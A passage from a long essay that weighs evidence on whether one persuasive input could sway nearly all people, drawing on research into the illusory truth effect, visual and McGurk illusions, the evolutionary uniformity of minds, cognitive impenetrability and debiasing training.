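Setting this equal to 32/50 gives γ of about 62 percent, with a plausible range of 47 to 76 percent. The method estimates approximately the share of people who are susceptible, but it can miss those whom the treatment moves only slightly, so the remaining 38 percent may not all be resistant.

Testing whether each person shows an effect takes a lot of data. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are usually slower when the word names a different colour. The average delay is about 50 milliseconds. Rouder and Haaf calculate that if each person does 100 trials of each kind, their measured delay has a standard error of about 28 milliseconds. Even if everybody's true delay were exactly 50 milliseconds, about 4 people in 100 would appear to be faster on the mismatched words, so a few apparent exceptions do not show that anyone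 is truly faster.

Better statistics do sometimes find real exceptions. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, a tendency called the *illusory truth effect*. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, reanalysed eight data sets covering 1,105 people. In five, the evidence that some people really do trust repeated statements less was roughly a thousand to one or stronger. The size of this minority is much less certain. The statistical estimate is around 20 percent, but the researchers warn against overinterpreting it, and they could identify only about 1 percent of participants as members with even 3-to-1 confidence.

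This is the kind of evidence the argument from variety needs, and it counts against the idea that repetition makes everyone more likely to believe a claim. But it doesn't show that the minority is safe, because repetition still changes what they believe. A propagandist who knew who they were could repeat a claim to turn them against it.

Finding out who resists is harder still. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, argue that studies of personality and the truth effect contradict one another largely because many measure individuals too poorly. They express the reliability of a measurement as

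*g*² / (*g*² + 2/*L*)

where *g* is the spread of true differences between people divided by the noise in a single answer, and *L* is the number of answers per person in each condition. Perfect reliability is 1. If *g* is 0.3, then 10 answers give a reliability of only 0.31, while 100 give 0.82. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this. It only makes researchers more confident in a correlation that noise has made too small.

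Real differences between minds might also protect them less than they seem to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the change they had computed for one classifier, VGG-19, on five others with different designs. It altered between 54 and 74 percent of their labels, compared with 78 percent for VGG-19. All six classifiers had learned from the same collection of photographs, which may partly explain the result. People with quite different brains could similarly share a weakness because they grew up with the same stories or read the same news.

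One input that moved 95 percent of people would establish the share claim at that level. Refuting the claim would require showing that every possible input falls short, including those nobody has tried, so finding people who resist one slogan or one illusion isn't enough. A better argument against the claim would identify something that any powerful exploit has to work through, such as a person's existing loyalties, and show that it varies enough between people to stop any single input from reaching nearly all of them.

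## How uniform human minds are

Whether one input could move nearly everyone depends on how alike people's minds are. Loyalties and memories vary, but there is an evolutionary reason to think that the machinery underneath varies much less. Tooby and Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, point out in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that everyone except an identical twin has a unique set of genes, yet almost everyone has two lungs, a stomach and a pancreas, connected in the same way. They argue that minds, like bodies, share a common design despite these genetic differences.

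### One design, many settings

The argument for uniformity rests on sexual reproduction. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, which breaks up combinations that worked well together. That does little harm to a trait that depends on one gene. But a complex organ may need hundreds, and a child who inherited only some of them would have a faulty organ or none. Such an organ can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everyone carries.

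*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives the example of six genes that are useful only together and each occur in 10 percent of a population. Only one individual in a million would have all six (0.1⁶), so the genes would bring almost no benefit and wouldn't spread. If an organ needs 100 genes and each occurs in 99 percent of people, only about 37 percent of people have the full set. For 99 percent of people to have all 100, each gene must occur in about 99.99 percent.

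Genes that only adjust an organ can vary freely. As Yudkowsky puts it, one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to differ mostly in degree, for example in how easily they get angry. They compare these differences to those that would result if everyone started with the same brain and then received 10,000 microscopic injuries in random places, plus a few larger ones.

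A species can still contain more than one design. Men and women differ in many coordinated ways, but everyone carries almost all the genes for both designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between them. In ants, a female's diet determines whether she becomes a worker or a queen. Apart from sex and age, Tooby and Cosmides see no evidence of distinct human types. They add that about 85 percent of human genetic variation is between members of the same local group, and only 7 percent is between races. Genes therefore give little reason to expect an exploit to work on one nation and fail on another.

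Tooby and Cosmides also offer an explanation of why genes vary so much if designs don't. A germ may go through nearly a million generations in one person's lifetime, so it has time to adapt to that person's proteins. It could then infect anyone with the same proteins. Mixing genes gives each child a combination that the parents' germs haven't adapted to. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Residents would find their way around all three equally well, but termites could eat only the wooden one.

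A germ resembles an exploit because it gets in through some feature of its host. If this theory is right, evolution has varied the materials people are made of, which germs attack, but not their overall design. That variation would not protect people against an idea that worked through the design.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a gene can spread even if it needs a partner that only 20 percent of the population carries, provided it does no harm without the partner. Natural selection then favours it a fifth as strongly as if everyone carried the partner. This weakens Yudkowsky's account of how a complex organ gets started, but a hundred genes still have to be common to turn up together reliably. Another reader argued that several personality types can persist if each does better when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides allow for this when a type depends on a few genes or a single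 switch. The same reader mentioned face blindness, which may affect 2 percent of people, but even a universal mechanism can be faulty in some people.

A more important limit is that a shared design leaves a lot to experience. Nearly everyone can learn a language, but a speech in Finnish won't persuade people who don't know Finnish. Similarly, Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone has a mechanism for sexual jealousy, but that some people never feel jealous because nothing has triggered it, and that a person's circumstances can make it easier or harder to trigger.

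When a reader asked whether ideas also had to be uniform, Yudkowsky answered that they didn't, because people can change many parts of an idea at once, which evolution can't do with an organ. The evolutionary argument therefore makes it plausible that exploits work on nearly everyone if they need only the presence of a common mechanism. It gives much less reason to expect this of exploits that need the mechanism to be unusually sensitive, or that depend on what someone has learned.

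### The dispute over the Müller-Lyer figure

Researchers can test how uniform human minds are by showing the same optical illusion to people all over the world. For decades, results from the Müller-Lyer illusion seemed to show that even basic vision differs between societies.

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported showing 12 versions of the Müller-Lyer illusion to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups. The true lengths of the lines differed from drawing to drawing, and participants said which line was longer. The illusion was strong in Evanston, Illinois, weaker in most of the African groups, and almost absent among San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa.

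Segall's team suspected that carpentry was the cause. To someone who grows up among rectangular buildings, splayed fins look like the far corner of a room, and folded-back fins look like the near corner of a house. This is a version of the depth-cue theory in which people learn the cues from buildings. Later writers concluded that most people who ever lived probably didn't see the illusion. If so, the figure exploits a habit that only people who live among right angles have.

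Amir and Firestone argue that this is almost certainly false. Some of their evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants chose the line with splayed fins as the longer one. They may have seen the corners of the transparent tank, but only from the inside, and the carpentry theory requires outside corners too.

The illusion also works by touch. Amir and Firestone describe a 1992 experiment in which Suzuki and Arashida had blindfolded people trace raised versions of the figure with a finger. The line with folded-back fins had to be about 30 percent longer than the other before the two felt equal. When people judged by eye, it had to be 28 percent longer. In other experiments, people blind from birth felt the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people did.

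Surgeons in north India treated nine children, aged 8 to 16, who had dense cataracts in both eyes, apparently from birth. When the eyepatch came off two days later, researchers showed each child several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. Every child picked the line with splayed fins as longer in every version.

Critics object that nine is a tiny sample and that some of the children may have had some sight as infants. Nine is enough to make guessing an unlikely explanation, because nine children who were guessing would all answer in line with the illusion only once in 512 tries. But it is too few to show that everybody sees the illusion. Even if 28 percent of such children didn't see it, a group of nine would all see it about one time in 20.

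Amir and Firestone also found serious problems in the old data. Segall's team discarded participants who chose the line with splayed fins every time, because it expected people to waver when the choice was hard. This may have removed some of the people most susceptible to the illusion. In some groups, the team discarded more than half of the participants. When everyone is included, the Zulu result moves closer to the Western ones. Interpreters translated the instructions, and one tester admitted wanting to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

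The buildings don't fit the theory well either. Only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round houses, and the Zulu were slightly more susceptible than average. Bété farmers in Ivory Coast, whose houses had rectangular doors and windows, were among the least susceptible. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the illusion was strongest among the Urali and Sholaga people of India, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle, and weaker among the English.

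This is a strong case against the idea that carpentry creates the illusion, but a weaker case that the illusion is equally strong everywhere, because finding faults in a measurement of differences doesn't show that there are none.

### The reply from Namibia

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, answered with new data from people in US and UK cities, a growing Namibian town, and rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences, even in effects that researchers had assumed to be universal, such as the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines between rows of staggered tiles appear to slope.

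The Coffer illusion is a black-and-white pattern in which people can see either rectangles, like the panels of a door, or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 percent of US and UK participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 percent of Himba people in traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. According to blue News (2025), 81 percent of the Americans and Britons saw only rectangles, and 48 percent of the villagers saw only circles. So about half of the villagers saw both shapes, compared with at most a fifth of the Americans and Britons.

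Amir and Firestone suggest that results with images of this kind may concern attention more than vision. The pattern contains both shapes, so neither group made a mistake. That explanation doesn't work for the café wall, where the lines are parallel and anyone who sees them slope is wrong. The distinction between attention and vision also matters little for exploits, because an exploit that depends on what people notice first will fail on people who notice something else.

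Someone who tested only Americans and Britons might have concluded that nearly all humans see rectangles first. A figure of 97 percent in one population can be a very bad guide to another. But remote villagers are a small share of people alive today, so an exploit could fail on all of them and still work on most of humanity.

Other differences are in strength or timing. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger when small circles surround it than when large ones do. Davidoff and colleagues (2016) found that British children clearly saw the illusion by the age of 7 or 8, while Himba children in remote areas showed no sign of it until 9 or 10. Himba adults in traditional villages do see it, but less strongly than people in towns. Town life may not be the cause. In *The relationships between urbanicity, general cognitive ability, and susceptibility to the Ebbinghaus illusion*, Caparos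 and Boissin (2024) investigated whether differences in general cognitive ability might explain the gap instead.

A study in Chennai, India, isolated one aspect of culture, literacy, and found that it made no detectable difference to whether people saw visual illusions. Russian scholars had claimed that people who couldn't read didn't see them. *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* (Dolan, 2021) reports that researchers showed 16 illusions of shape and 6 of colour to 66 adults who couldn't read, 30 who had only been to primary school and 62 with at least ten years of education. The groups were similar in social and economic position. But all the participants lived in the same city and answered only one yes-or-no question about each picture, so the study doesn't rule out effects of surroundings or small differences in how strong the illusions appeared.

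Culture may matter more for tasks closer to persuasion. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a study that found no strong difference between people in the US and China in how they saw the Ebbinghaus illusion. When participants described a picture, though, those in China said more about the background and those in the US said more about the objects in front. Michael Frank, a psychologist who worked on the study, says the tasks with differences tended to involve language and slow, effortful reasoning. An argument needs both, so similarities in visual perception are only weak evidence that the same argument would persuade everyone.

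### Why a fish might make the same mistake

The Müller-Lyer illusion also affects horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons, according to the studies that Amir and Firestone collect. Guppies seem to see the Ebbinghaus illusion, because they prefer to swim through larger holes and also choose a hole that only looks larger because of the circles around it. These animals have very different brains from people, so a quirk of the human brain can't be the whole explanation.

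People may misjudge the Müller-Lyer figure in the same way because they live in the same world. Howe and Purves scanned real scenes with a laser to measure the distance to every point in each image. They then searched the images for matches to the figure's lines and fins and checked how large the real objects were. Lines with splayed fins were more likely to come from physically longer objects. The pattern was just as strong in landscapes of grass and trees as in scenes with buildings.

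On this account, seeing the line with splayed fins as longer is a good guess that is wrong for a drawing. Evolution could have built the guess into an animal's brain, or the animal could learn it. The evidence from the newly sighted children makes it less likely that humans learn it by sight.

An exploit that relies on a quirk of one brain design won't affect minds of another design, but one that relies on a regularity in the world may work on any mind that has adapted to that regularity. For example, if confident speakers are usually right, many kinds of mind could learn to trust confidence, and a confident liar could then fool all of them.

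Natural scenes probably aren't the full explanation. Amir and Firestone don't commit to it, partly because the illusion also works by touch. They also mention a computer model of the brain's visual pathway that shows the illusion, which suggests the way visual systems process images may contribute. The sharks and dogs described earlier showed no clear sign of the illusion, though they live in the same world as guppies and people.

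### The McGurk effect

In the McGurk effect, a person watches a face say "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and hears "da". Harry McGurk and John MacDonald reported in 1976 that this happened to 98 percent of adults, which made it look like an exploit that worked on nearly everyone. In a study they published two years later, the figure for the same combination was 64 percent.

*Variability and stability in the McGurk effect* (Basu Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp, 2015) tested 165 American students with 12 videos from earlier research and the internet. Participants saw each video ten times and repeated aloud what they had heard. Some never experienced the illusion, while others experienced it every time. Later studies with other videos found similarly wide ranges. The table gives results from this study, from *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers*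 (Magnotti and colleagues, 2025), and from a Japanese study, *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception of the McGurk effect*.

| Participants | Average rate of illusion | Weakest to strongest video | Least to most susceptible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 US students | 37% | 17–58% | 0–100% |
| 307 people in China and the US | 46% | 14–83% | 0–100% |
| 80 Japanese speakers | 23% | 3–78% | 0–91% |

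The averages combine very different results. For a typical video, 77 percent of the American students heard the illusion either almost every time or almost never. One student averaged 50 percent across the videos, but six of them rarely worked on this student and five nearly always did. Individual rates were also stable, changing by an average of only 2 percentage points among the 40 students who came back at least a year later.

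This could be explained by supposing that each video has a certain strength and that each person hears the illusion when the strength passes their threshold. Someone who resists a weak video may then still fall for a stronger one. This fits the evolutionary argument, in which people share a mechanism but differ in its settings. It can't be quite right, though, because people don't all rank the videos in the same order. In Magnotti and colleagues' study, one video worked better on Americans and two worked better on Chinese participants.

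The two nationalities had similar averages, 48 percent in China and 44 percent in the US, and nationality explained only 0.2 percent of the variation. Several earlier studies had found Chinese speakers less susceptible, but often with very few people. According to Magnotti and colleagues, a study with 15 people in each group would have only an 18 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points. When individuals vary this much, small groups can easily differ by chance. The Japanese average is lower, but those participants saw a different set of videos, which may account for the whole difference.

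The form of the question also affects how often people report the illusion. Basu Mallick and colleagues had one group type whatever they heard and another choose from three options, one of which was the illusory sound. The first group reported the illusion 42 percent of the time and the second 69 percent. Getz and Toscano (2019), in *McGurk doesn’t work*, found few illusory responses in any condition they tried, and argue that the effect comes from individual differences and task demands. This probably goes too far, since some people reported the illusion every time in experiments that offered them no options.

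The original 98 percent may have been accurate for those adults and that recording, which no longer exists, but it was a poor guide to how people respond to mismatched lips and voices in general. The 46 percent average in the larger study could lead someone to underestimate what a single video can do, since the strongest one worked 83 percent of the time. A persuader can test many inputs and use only the best, so the average success rate is a poor guide to how many people the best one could reach.

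### Are some people harder to fool in general?

Evidence from Michael Herzog's research group suggests that a person who resists one illusion lacks that particular weakness rather than being hard to fool in general. People who are strongly affected by one version of an illusion tend to be strongly affected by other versions of it, but this predicts little about how they respond to different illusions. Each illusion seems to depend largely on a factor of its own.

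Noisy measurements could make related weaknesses look unrelated, as they do in studies of the truth effect. Cretenoud, Grzeczkowski and colleagues (2021) checked for this with seven illusions in *Individual differences in the perception of visual illusions are stable across eyes*. Individual differences were stable over time, and two ways of measuring them gave similar results, so unstable measurements are unlikely to explain the weak links between illusions.

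Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023), in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor of illusion sensitivity*, instead found evidence of a common factor in people's sensitivity to different illusions, which they call Factor i. They tested 250 people on ten illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and the Ebbinghaus, varying the strength of each and measuring errors and response times. More agreeable people tended to be more sensitive to illusions, and more antagonistic people less so.

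The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a common factor can exist and still predict very little about any one illusion if all the illusions are weakly related to each other. The methods also differ. Makowski and colleagues scored performance on a task, so a general habit of answering quickly or carelessly might have affected all ten scores. For now, the stronger evidence is that a person's response to one illusion poorly predicts their response to another.

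Someone who resists one exploit is more likely to resist another if susceptibility to the two is correlated. Suppose two exploits each work on 80 percent of people, and someone has resisted the first. If the two susceptibilities are independent, this person has a 20 percent chance of resisting the second, the same as anyone else. If each susceptibility follows a bell curve and their correlation is 0.5, the chance is about 44 percent. If a single trait decides both, the person is certain to resist the second. The share of people who resist both exploits is 4 percent with independent susceptibilities, about 9 percent with a correlation of 0.5, and 20 percent with a single trait, and the gap grows as a persuader adds exploits.

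If there were a strong general factor, a population would therefore have a lasting group of people who are hard to fool, and tests on harmless illusions might help to find them. These studies measured vision, though, and judging the length of a line is very different from judging a prophet or a politician. If weaknesses to persuasion are as separate from one another as weaknesses to illusions appear to be, each exploit would fail on a different group of people. Someone who had seen through one false idea would then be only slightly more likely than others to see through the next.

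## Illusions and errors that survive being known

Recognizing an illusion doesn't make it go away. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure knows they are equal, and would cut two sticks to the same length if asked to copy them, yet one line still looks longer. If a shared exploit persisted the way this appearance does, warning people about it would do little to weaken it. Whether an exploit survives being known may therefore depend on whether it works on how things look, what people believe or what they do.

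### Why the lines still look unequal

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind contains *modules*, systems that each do one job using only some of the information in the mind. He called this restriction *informational encapsulation*, and the Müller-Lyer figure was a prominent example. As Amir and Firestone recount, he later argued that knowing the lines are equal doesn't change how they look, because vision has no access to that knowledge.

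The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), defines a closely related property, cognitive impenetrability. A mental process is *cognitively penetrable* if changing what someone believes or wants can change its output in a way that makes sense given the new belief or desire, and *cognitively impenetrable* if not. Working out what caused a noise outside is penetrable, because someone who learns that the neighbours are moving house will start to take the thuds for furniture. Pylyshyn claims impenetrability only for *early vision*, the part of seeing that works out the shapes and positions of surfaces before the viewer recognises what they belong to.

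On his account, a viewer who has measured the lines goes through roughly these steps:

1. Light from the drawing forms an image in each eye.
2. Early vision estimates lengths, angles and depth from the whole image, fins included.
3. The estimate makes one line longer than the other, so one line looks longer.
4. The viewer compares how the lines look with the memory of the ruler, and judges that they are equal.

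The measurement comes in at step 4 and has no effect on step 2. Measuring more carefully wouldn't help, because the viewer already believes the measurement.

Early vision can use a lot of information and still be impenetrable, as long as that information doesn't include the viewer's beliefs and wishes. It has built-in assumptions about light and geometry, and it uses one part of an image to interpret another. Other senses can also affect what people see. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), mention a single flash of light that seems to flicker when several beeps accompany it. The beeps have their effect in less than a tenth of a second, whether the viewer likes it or not.

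People can also change what they see by changing the input. Covering the fins with strips of paper removes the illusion, but only because early vision then processes a different image. Pylyshyn treats attention similarly. A belief can lead someone to look at one part of a picture rather than another, but this happens before early vision processes the image.

### Does belief change what people see?

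Many psychologists have denied that vision is impenetrable. In 1947, Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than rich children did. According to Pylyshyn, this work inspired about 300 experiments over the next decade. In one, people needed a much longer look to recognise a black ace of hearts than an ordinary playing card.

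If beliefs shaped vision thoroughly, a ruler would be much less useful, because two people who disagreed about the lines might each see a measurement that matched what they already thought. Philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn cited Bruner's experiments when they argued that theory affects every observation. Vision's impenetrability to belief keeps the illusion going, but it also allows people with opposite beliefs to read the same number off a ruler.

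Firestone and Scholl report that later researchers could reproduce the coin result only when people judged the coins from memory, not while looking at them. But similar claims came back. Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that thoughts, feelings or abilities change what people see. Supposedly, for example, hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack, and the world looks darker to people who have been thinking about a misdeed.

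Firestone and Scholl reply that none of these studies provides compelling evidence, and that a handful of mistakes can account for them all. They expose one mistake with a test named after the painter El Greco, whose human figures are oddly elongated. An eye defect that stretched his view of the world would not explain these figures, although some people once thought it did. It would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out and the figures would have had normal proportions.

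The study of misdeeds asked people to recall something ethical or unethical they had done and then rate the brightness of the room with a number. Firestone and Scholl repeated it, but had people choose a patch of grey to match the room's brightness. If guilt made the world look darker, it would make the patches look darker too, and both groups would choose the same patch. Those who had recalled something unethical still chose a darker one, so recalling a misdeed had changed their answers but apparently not how the room looked.

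Another study had found that people holding a wide rod across their bodies judged a gap between two poles to be narrower. Firestone and Scholl had people match the gap to a second gap. If the rod affected vision, both gaps should have looked narrower and the effect should have cancelled out, but people still reported a narrower gap. Later experiments traced the effect to the demands of the task, such as participants' guesses about what the researchers expected.

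The El Greco test catches only distortions that would affect the object and the means of reporting it equally, and finding mistakes in many studies doesn't prove that belief never affects vision. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, argues against Pylyshyn that early vision is at best one component of perception, and that most theories in which knowledge shapes perception are about other components. Recognising a playing card may depend on what someone expects, even if seeing its edges doesn't. Pylyshyn allows that knowledge affects how people identify what they see. The best-supported examples of impenetrability are therefore appearances such as length and brightness, which are very different from convictions.

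### When a claim only seems true

People can stop believing an illusion even when it still looks the same. A ruler corrects the viewer's false belief about the two lines because it measures those particular lines, and the viewer trusts it more than a glance. Many beliefs can't be checked this way. Someone who learns that repetition makes claims seem truer still doesn't know whether a particular repeated claim is true, or how much to discount it. Knowing about a bias therefore protects people differently from knowing the fact, and often they know only about the bias.

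The illusory truth effect is a good test of whether knowing the fact is enough. On the usual explanation, people read a familiar statement more easily and take this ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, as a sign that the statement is true. Like apparent length, fluency is then a matter of how something seems, and people may or may not judge accordingly.

The average effect of repetition is modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it found that repetition raises a statement's average truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations (*g* = 0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, this would lift a middling statement above about 64 percent of new ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*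 (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) found a difference of 1.12 standard deviations between people's ratings of true and false news. The two analyses cover different material, but repetition seems to matter much less than whatever lets people tell true news from false. The effect of repetition also varied a lot between studies, depending partly on how long people saw a statement the first time and whether anything indicated that it was true or false.

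In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" seem truer even to participants who knew better. They judged what participants knew both from general norms about which facts people know and by testing each participant. Psychologists had assumed that repetition would sway people only when they didn't know the answer. The researchers call the effect *knowledge neglect*, because the person has the right answer in memory but doesn't use it.

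*Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences* (2019), by De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Unkelbach and Greifeneder told people whether each statement was true or false as they judged it. The participants were still more likely to call a statement true if they had seen it before. Among errors of belief, this is the closest to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to people who know they are the same length.

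But people can answer "true" without quite believing a statement. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses response times with a model in which evidence builds up until there is enough for one answer or the other. People read repeated statements faster and also leaned towards answering "true" from the start. This leaning remained when the analysis covered only the time they spent answering, but repetition made the evidence build up faster only when reading time was included. Some of the illusory truth effect may therefore be a habit of answering "true" to familiar statements, which needn't change what a person would bet money on.

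### Does knowledge or fluency come first?

Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people arrive at an answer. Both models use three probabilities:

- *K* is the chance that the person retrieves the relevant fact from memory.
- *F* is the chance that fluency settles the answer.
- *G* is the chance that a person who is guessing answers "true".

In the *knowledge-first* model, the person searches memory and answers correctly if the search succeeds. Fluency matters only if it fails. A fluent statement then gets the answer "true", and otherwise the person guesses. The chance of calling a false statement true is

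(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

In the *fluency-first* model, a fluent statement gets the answer "true" straight away, whatever the person knows. Only if fluency doesn't settle the matter does the person search memory, and then guess if the search fails. The chance of calling a false statement true is now

*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose that repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3 and that guesses are evenly split, so *G* is 0.5. The table shows how often people would call a false statement true when it is new and when it is repeated.

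| Chance of retrieving the fact (*K*) | Knowledge first, new | Knowledge first, repeated | Fluency first, new | Fluency first, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 26% | 28% | 44% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

The models make identical predictions for statements people know nothing about, and their predictions differ most for falsehoods that everybody recognises. If people consult their knowledge first, repeating such a falsehood doesn't make them more likely to believe it. If they rely on fluency first, repetition increases belief in it even more than in an obscure falsehood. True statements that everybody knows are a poor test because people call nearly all of them true anyway.

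Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The knowledge-first model had more parameters than could be estimated from the data. It also assumed that people retrieve a fact as easily from a false statement as from a true one, although a true statement should be a better prompt because it matches what is in memory. Some of the supposedly known falsehoods weren't well known, since a falsehood could count as known if only 60 percent of people in an earlier test had got it right. After Shechter and Klauer revised the models, both did about equally well on seven older data sets, so those data can't show whether fluency or knowledge comes first.

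They then ran two experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, 198 people recruited online rated 60 statements for interest and later judged 120 as true or false. Some of the falsehoods were plausible and others were absurd. Repetition raised the rate of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. Of the two models, only the knowledge-first one fitted these results well.

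In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg read a hint before each statement. A helpful hint for the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, for example, mentioned that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Students were much more accurate after helpful hints than after irrelevant ones, but helpful hints didn't detectably shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though this time it also failed the standard test of fit. Both models predict that repetition will affect false statements more than true ones, but it affected true ones more.

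The new evidence suggests that knowledge outweighs fluency, but repetition had a small effect even on absurd falsehoods, so knowledge may not protect people completely. A propagandist would probably achieve little by repeating what people plainly know to be false, and much more by repeating claims that few people can check. These experiments used trivia, so they are a weak guide to how repetition affects religious or political convictions.

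### Does intelligence help?

Intelligence could plausibly weaken or strengthen the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer. Intelligent people might be better at ignoring how easy a repeated statement is to read, but they might also remember statements better and so find them easier to read the second time. De keersmaecker and colleagues' 2019 paper reports seven studies with 2,196 people, using trivia and partisan news headlines. Every study found the effect, but together they gave no evidence that its size depended on intelligence, a preference for analytic over intuitive thinking, or dislike of uncertainty.

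These studies could have missed a weak correlation with intelligence. In the first, each person judged only 20 statements, about half of them repeated. For a test that short, the formula from Zajdler and Schnuerch gives a reliability of about 0.31, if people differ as much as in the example described earlier. That would shrink a true correlation of 0.2 to about 0.11. The results are therefore better evidence that intelligence doesn't protect people strongly than that it doesn't protect them at all.

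A later project measured each person much more thoroughly. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 200 judgements from each of 543 people, 108,600 in total, in five sessions over 33 days. Some people consistently showed a large effect, and others showed almost none. People who said they preferred things that are easy to process tended to show a somewhat larger effect.

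The project found nobody whom repetition consistently made more sceptical. This casts doubt on Schnuerch and colleagues' apparent finding that a minority trusted repeated statements less. Perhaps such reversals are real but temporary, or depend on the statements used. Repetition therefore seems to be an exploit that fails on some people but rarely backfires, so a persuader can use it on a whole population with little risk.

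### Paying people to think harder

Many economists suspect that people make errors in experiments because they have no reason to try. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. For a correct answer, some could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) and others 13,000 shillings, more than the typical student's monthly income.

In one problem about breast cancer screening, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the test is positive for 8 of those 10. It is also positive for about 95 of the 990 women without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8 in 103 chance, or 7.8 percent, of having cancer. Most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

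The students spent about 40 percent longer on each problem when the bonus was large, but their answers hardly improved. The only clear gain was on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, where the share of correct answers rose from 38 to 48 percent. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Even with a month's income at stake, between 40 and 90 percent of answers were wrong, depending on the task. The 68 economists and students who forecast the results had expected considerably more improvement.

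Rewording a problem helped more than paying for correct answers. When students had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about numbers and colours, 14 percent chose correctly. On a puzzle with the same logic, about checking whether people in a bar were old enough to drink, 57 percent did. Enke and colleagues suggest that people often need a better way of looking at a problem, and that extra effort doesn't supply one.

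Nobody told the students which errors to look out for, so this experiment tests motivation rather than knowledge. It suggests that high stakes alone won't help people escape an exploit. A society that reflected very hard on its values could still repeat a mistake if nobody found a better way to think about it.

### Training

Teaching people about their errors works better than paying them. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave people one training session, either a video of about 30 minutes or a computer game of about an hour. One experiment covered three biases, including *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The other covered three more, including *anchoring*, which is relying too heavily on the first number one sees.

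The games reduced overall bias scores by 46 percent in the first experiment and 32 percent in the second. Two or three months later, the reductions were still 35 and 24 percent. The videos initially reduced scores by less, 19 and 26 percent. The first video's reduction held steady at 20 percent, but the second's fell to 19 percent, losing about a quarter of its effect, as the games did. Some biases came back more than others. After three months, the video had almost no effect on *projection*, the assumption that other people think and feel as one does.

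The game in the first experiment covered only three of the six kinds of confirmation bias that the researchers measured. Two months later, players had also improved on the other three, so they had learned something more general than how to answer particular questions.

People who watched the videos were better at recognising and naming biases immediately afterwards, but those who played the games showed less bias overall. Knowing about an error and avoiding it are therefore partly separate skills. The games gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes, which may explain why they showed less bias, though the games also took twice as long. The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement in both groups could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly.

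*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in semester-long critical thinking classes with an untrained group of 284 students in other philosophy classes. The critical thinking students first agreed to each rule in an easy case, such as the rule that money already spent is no reason to continue with a bad plan. For the rest of the semester, they practised spotting harder cases where the same rule applied.

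Students then rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). In every case the facts gave little or no support, so lower scores are better. The table shows average scores for the 94 students who also answered new questions 16 months after the course.

| Error | Trained, before | Trained, after | Trained, 16 months later | Untrained, 16 months later |
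|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause from correlation | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Forgetting that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Continuing because of money or effort already spent | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
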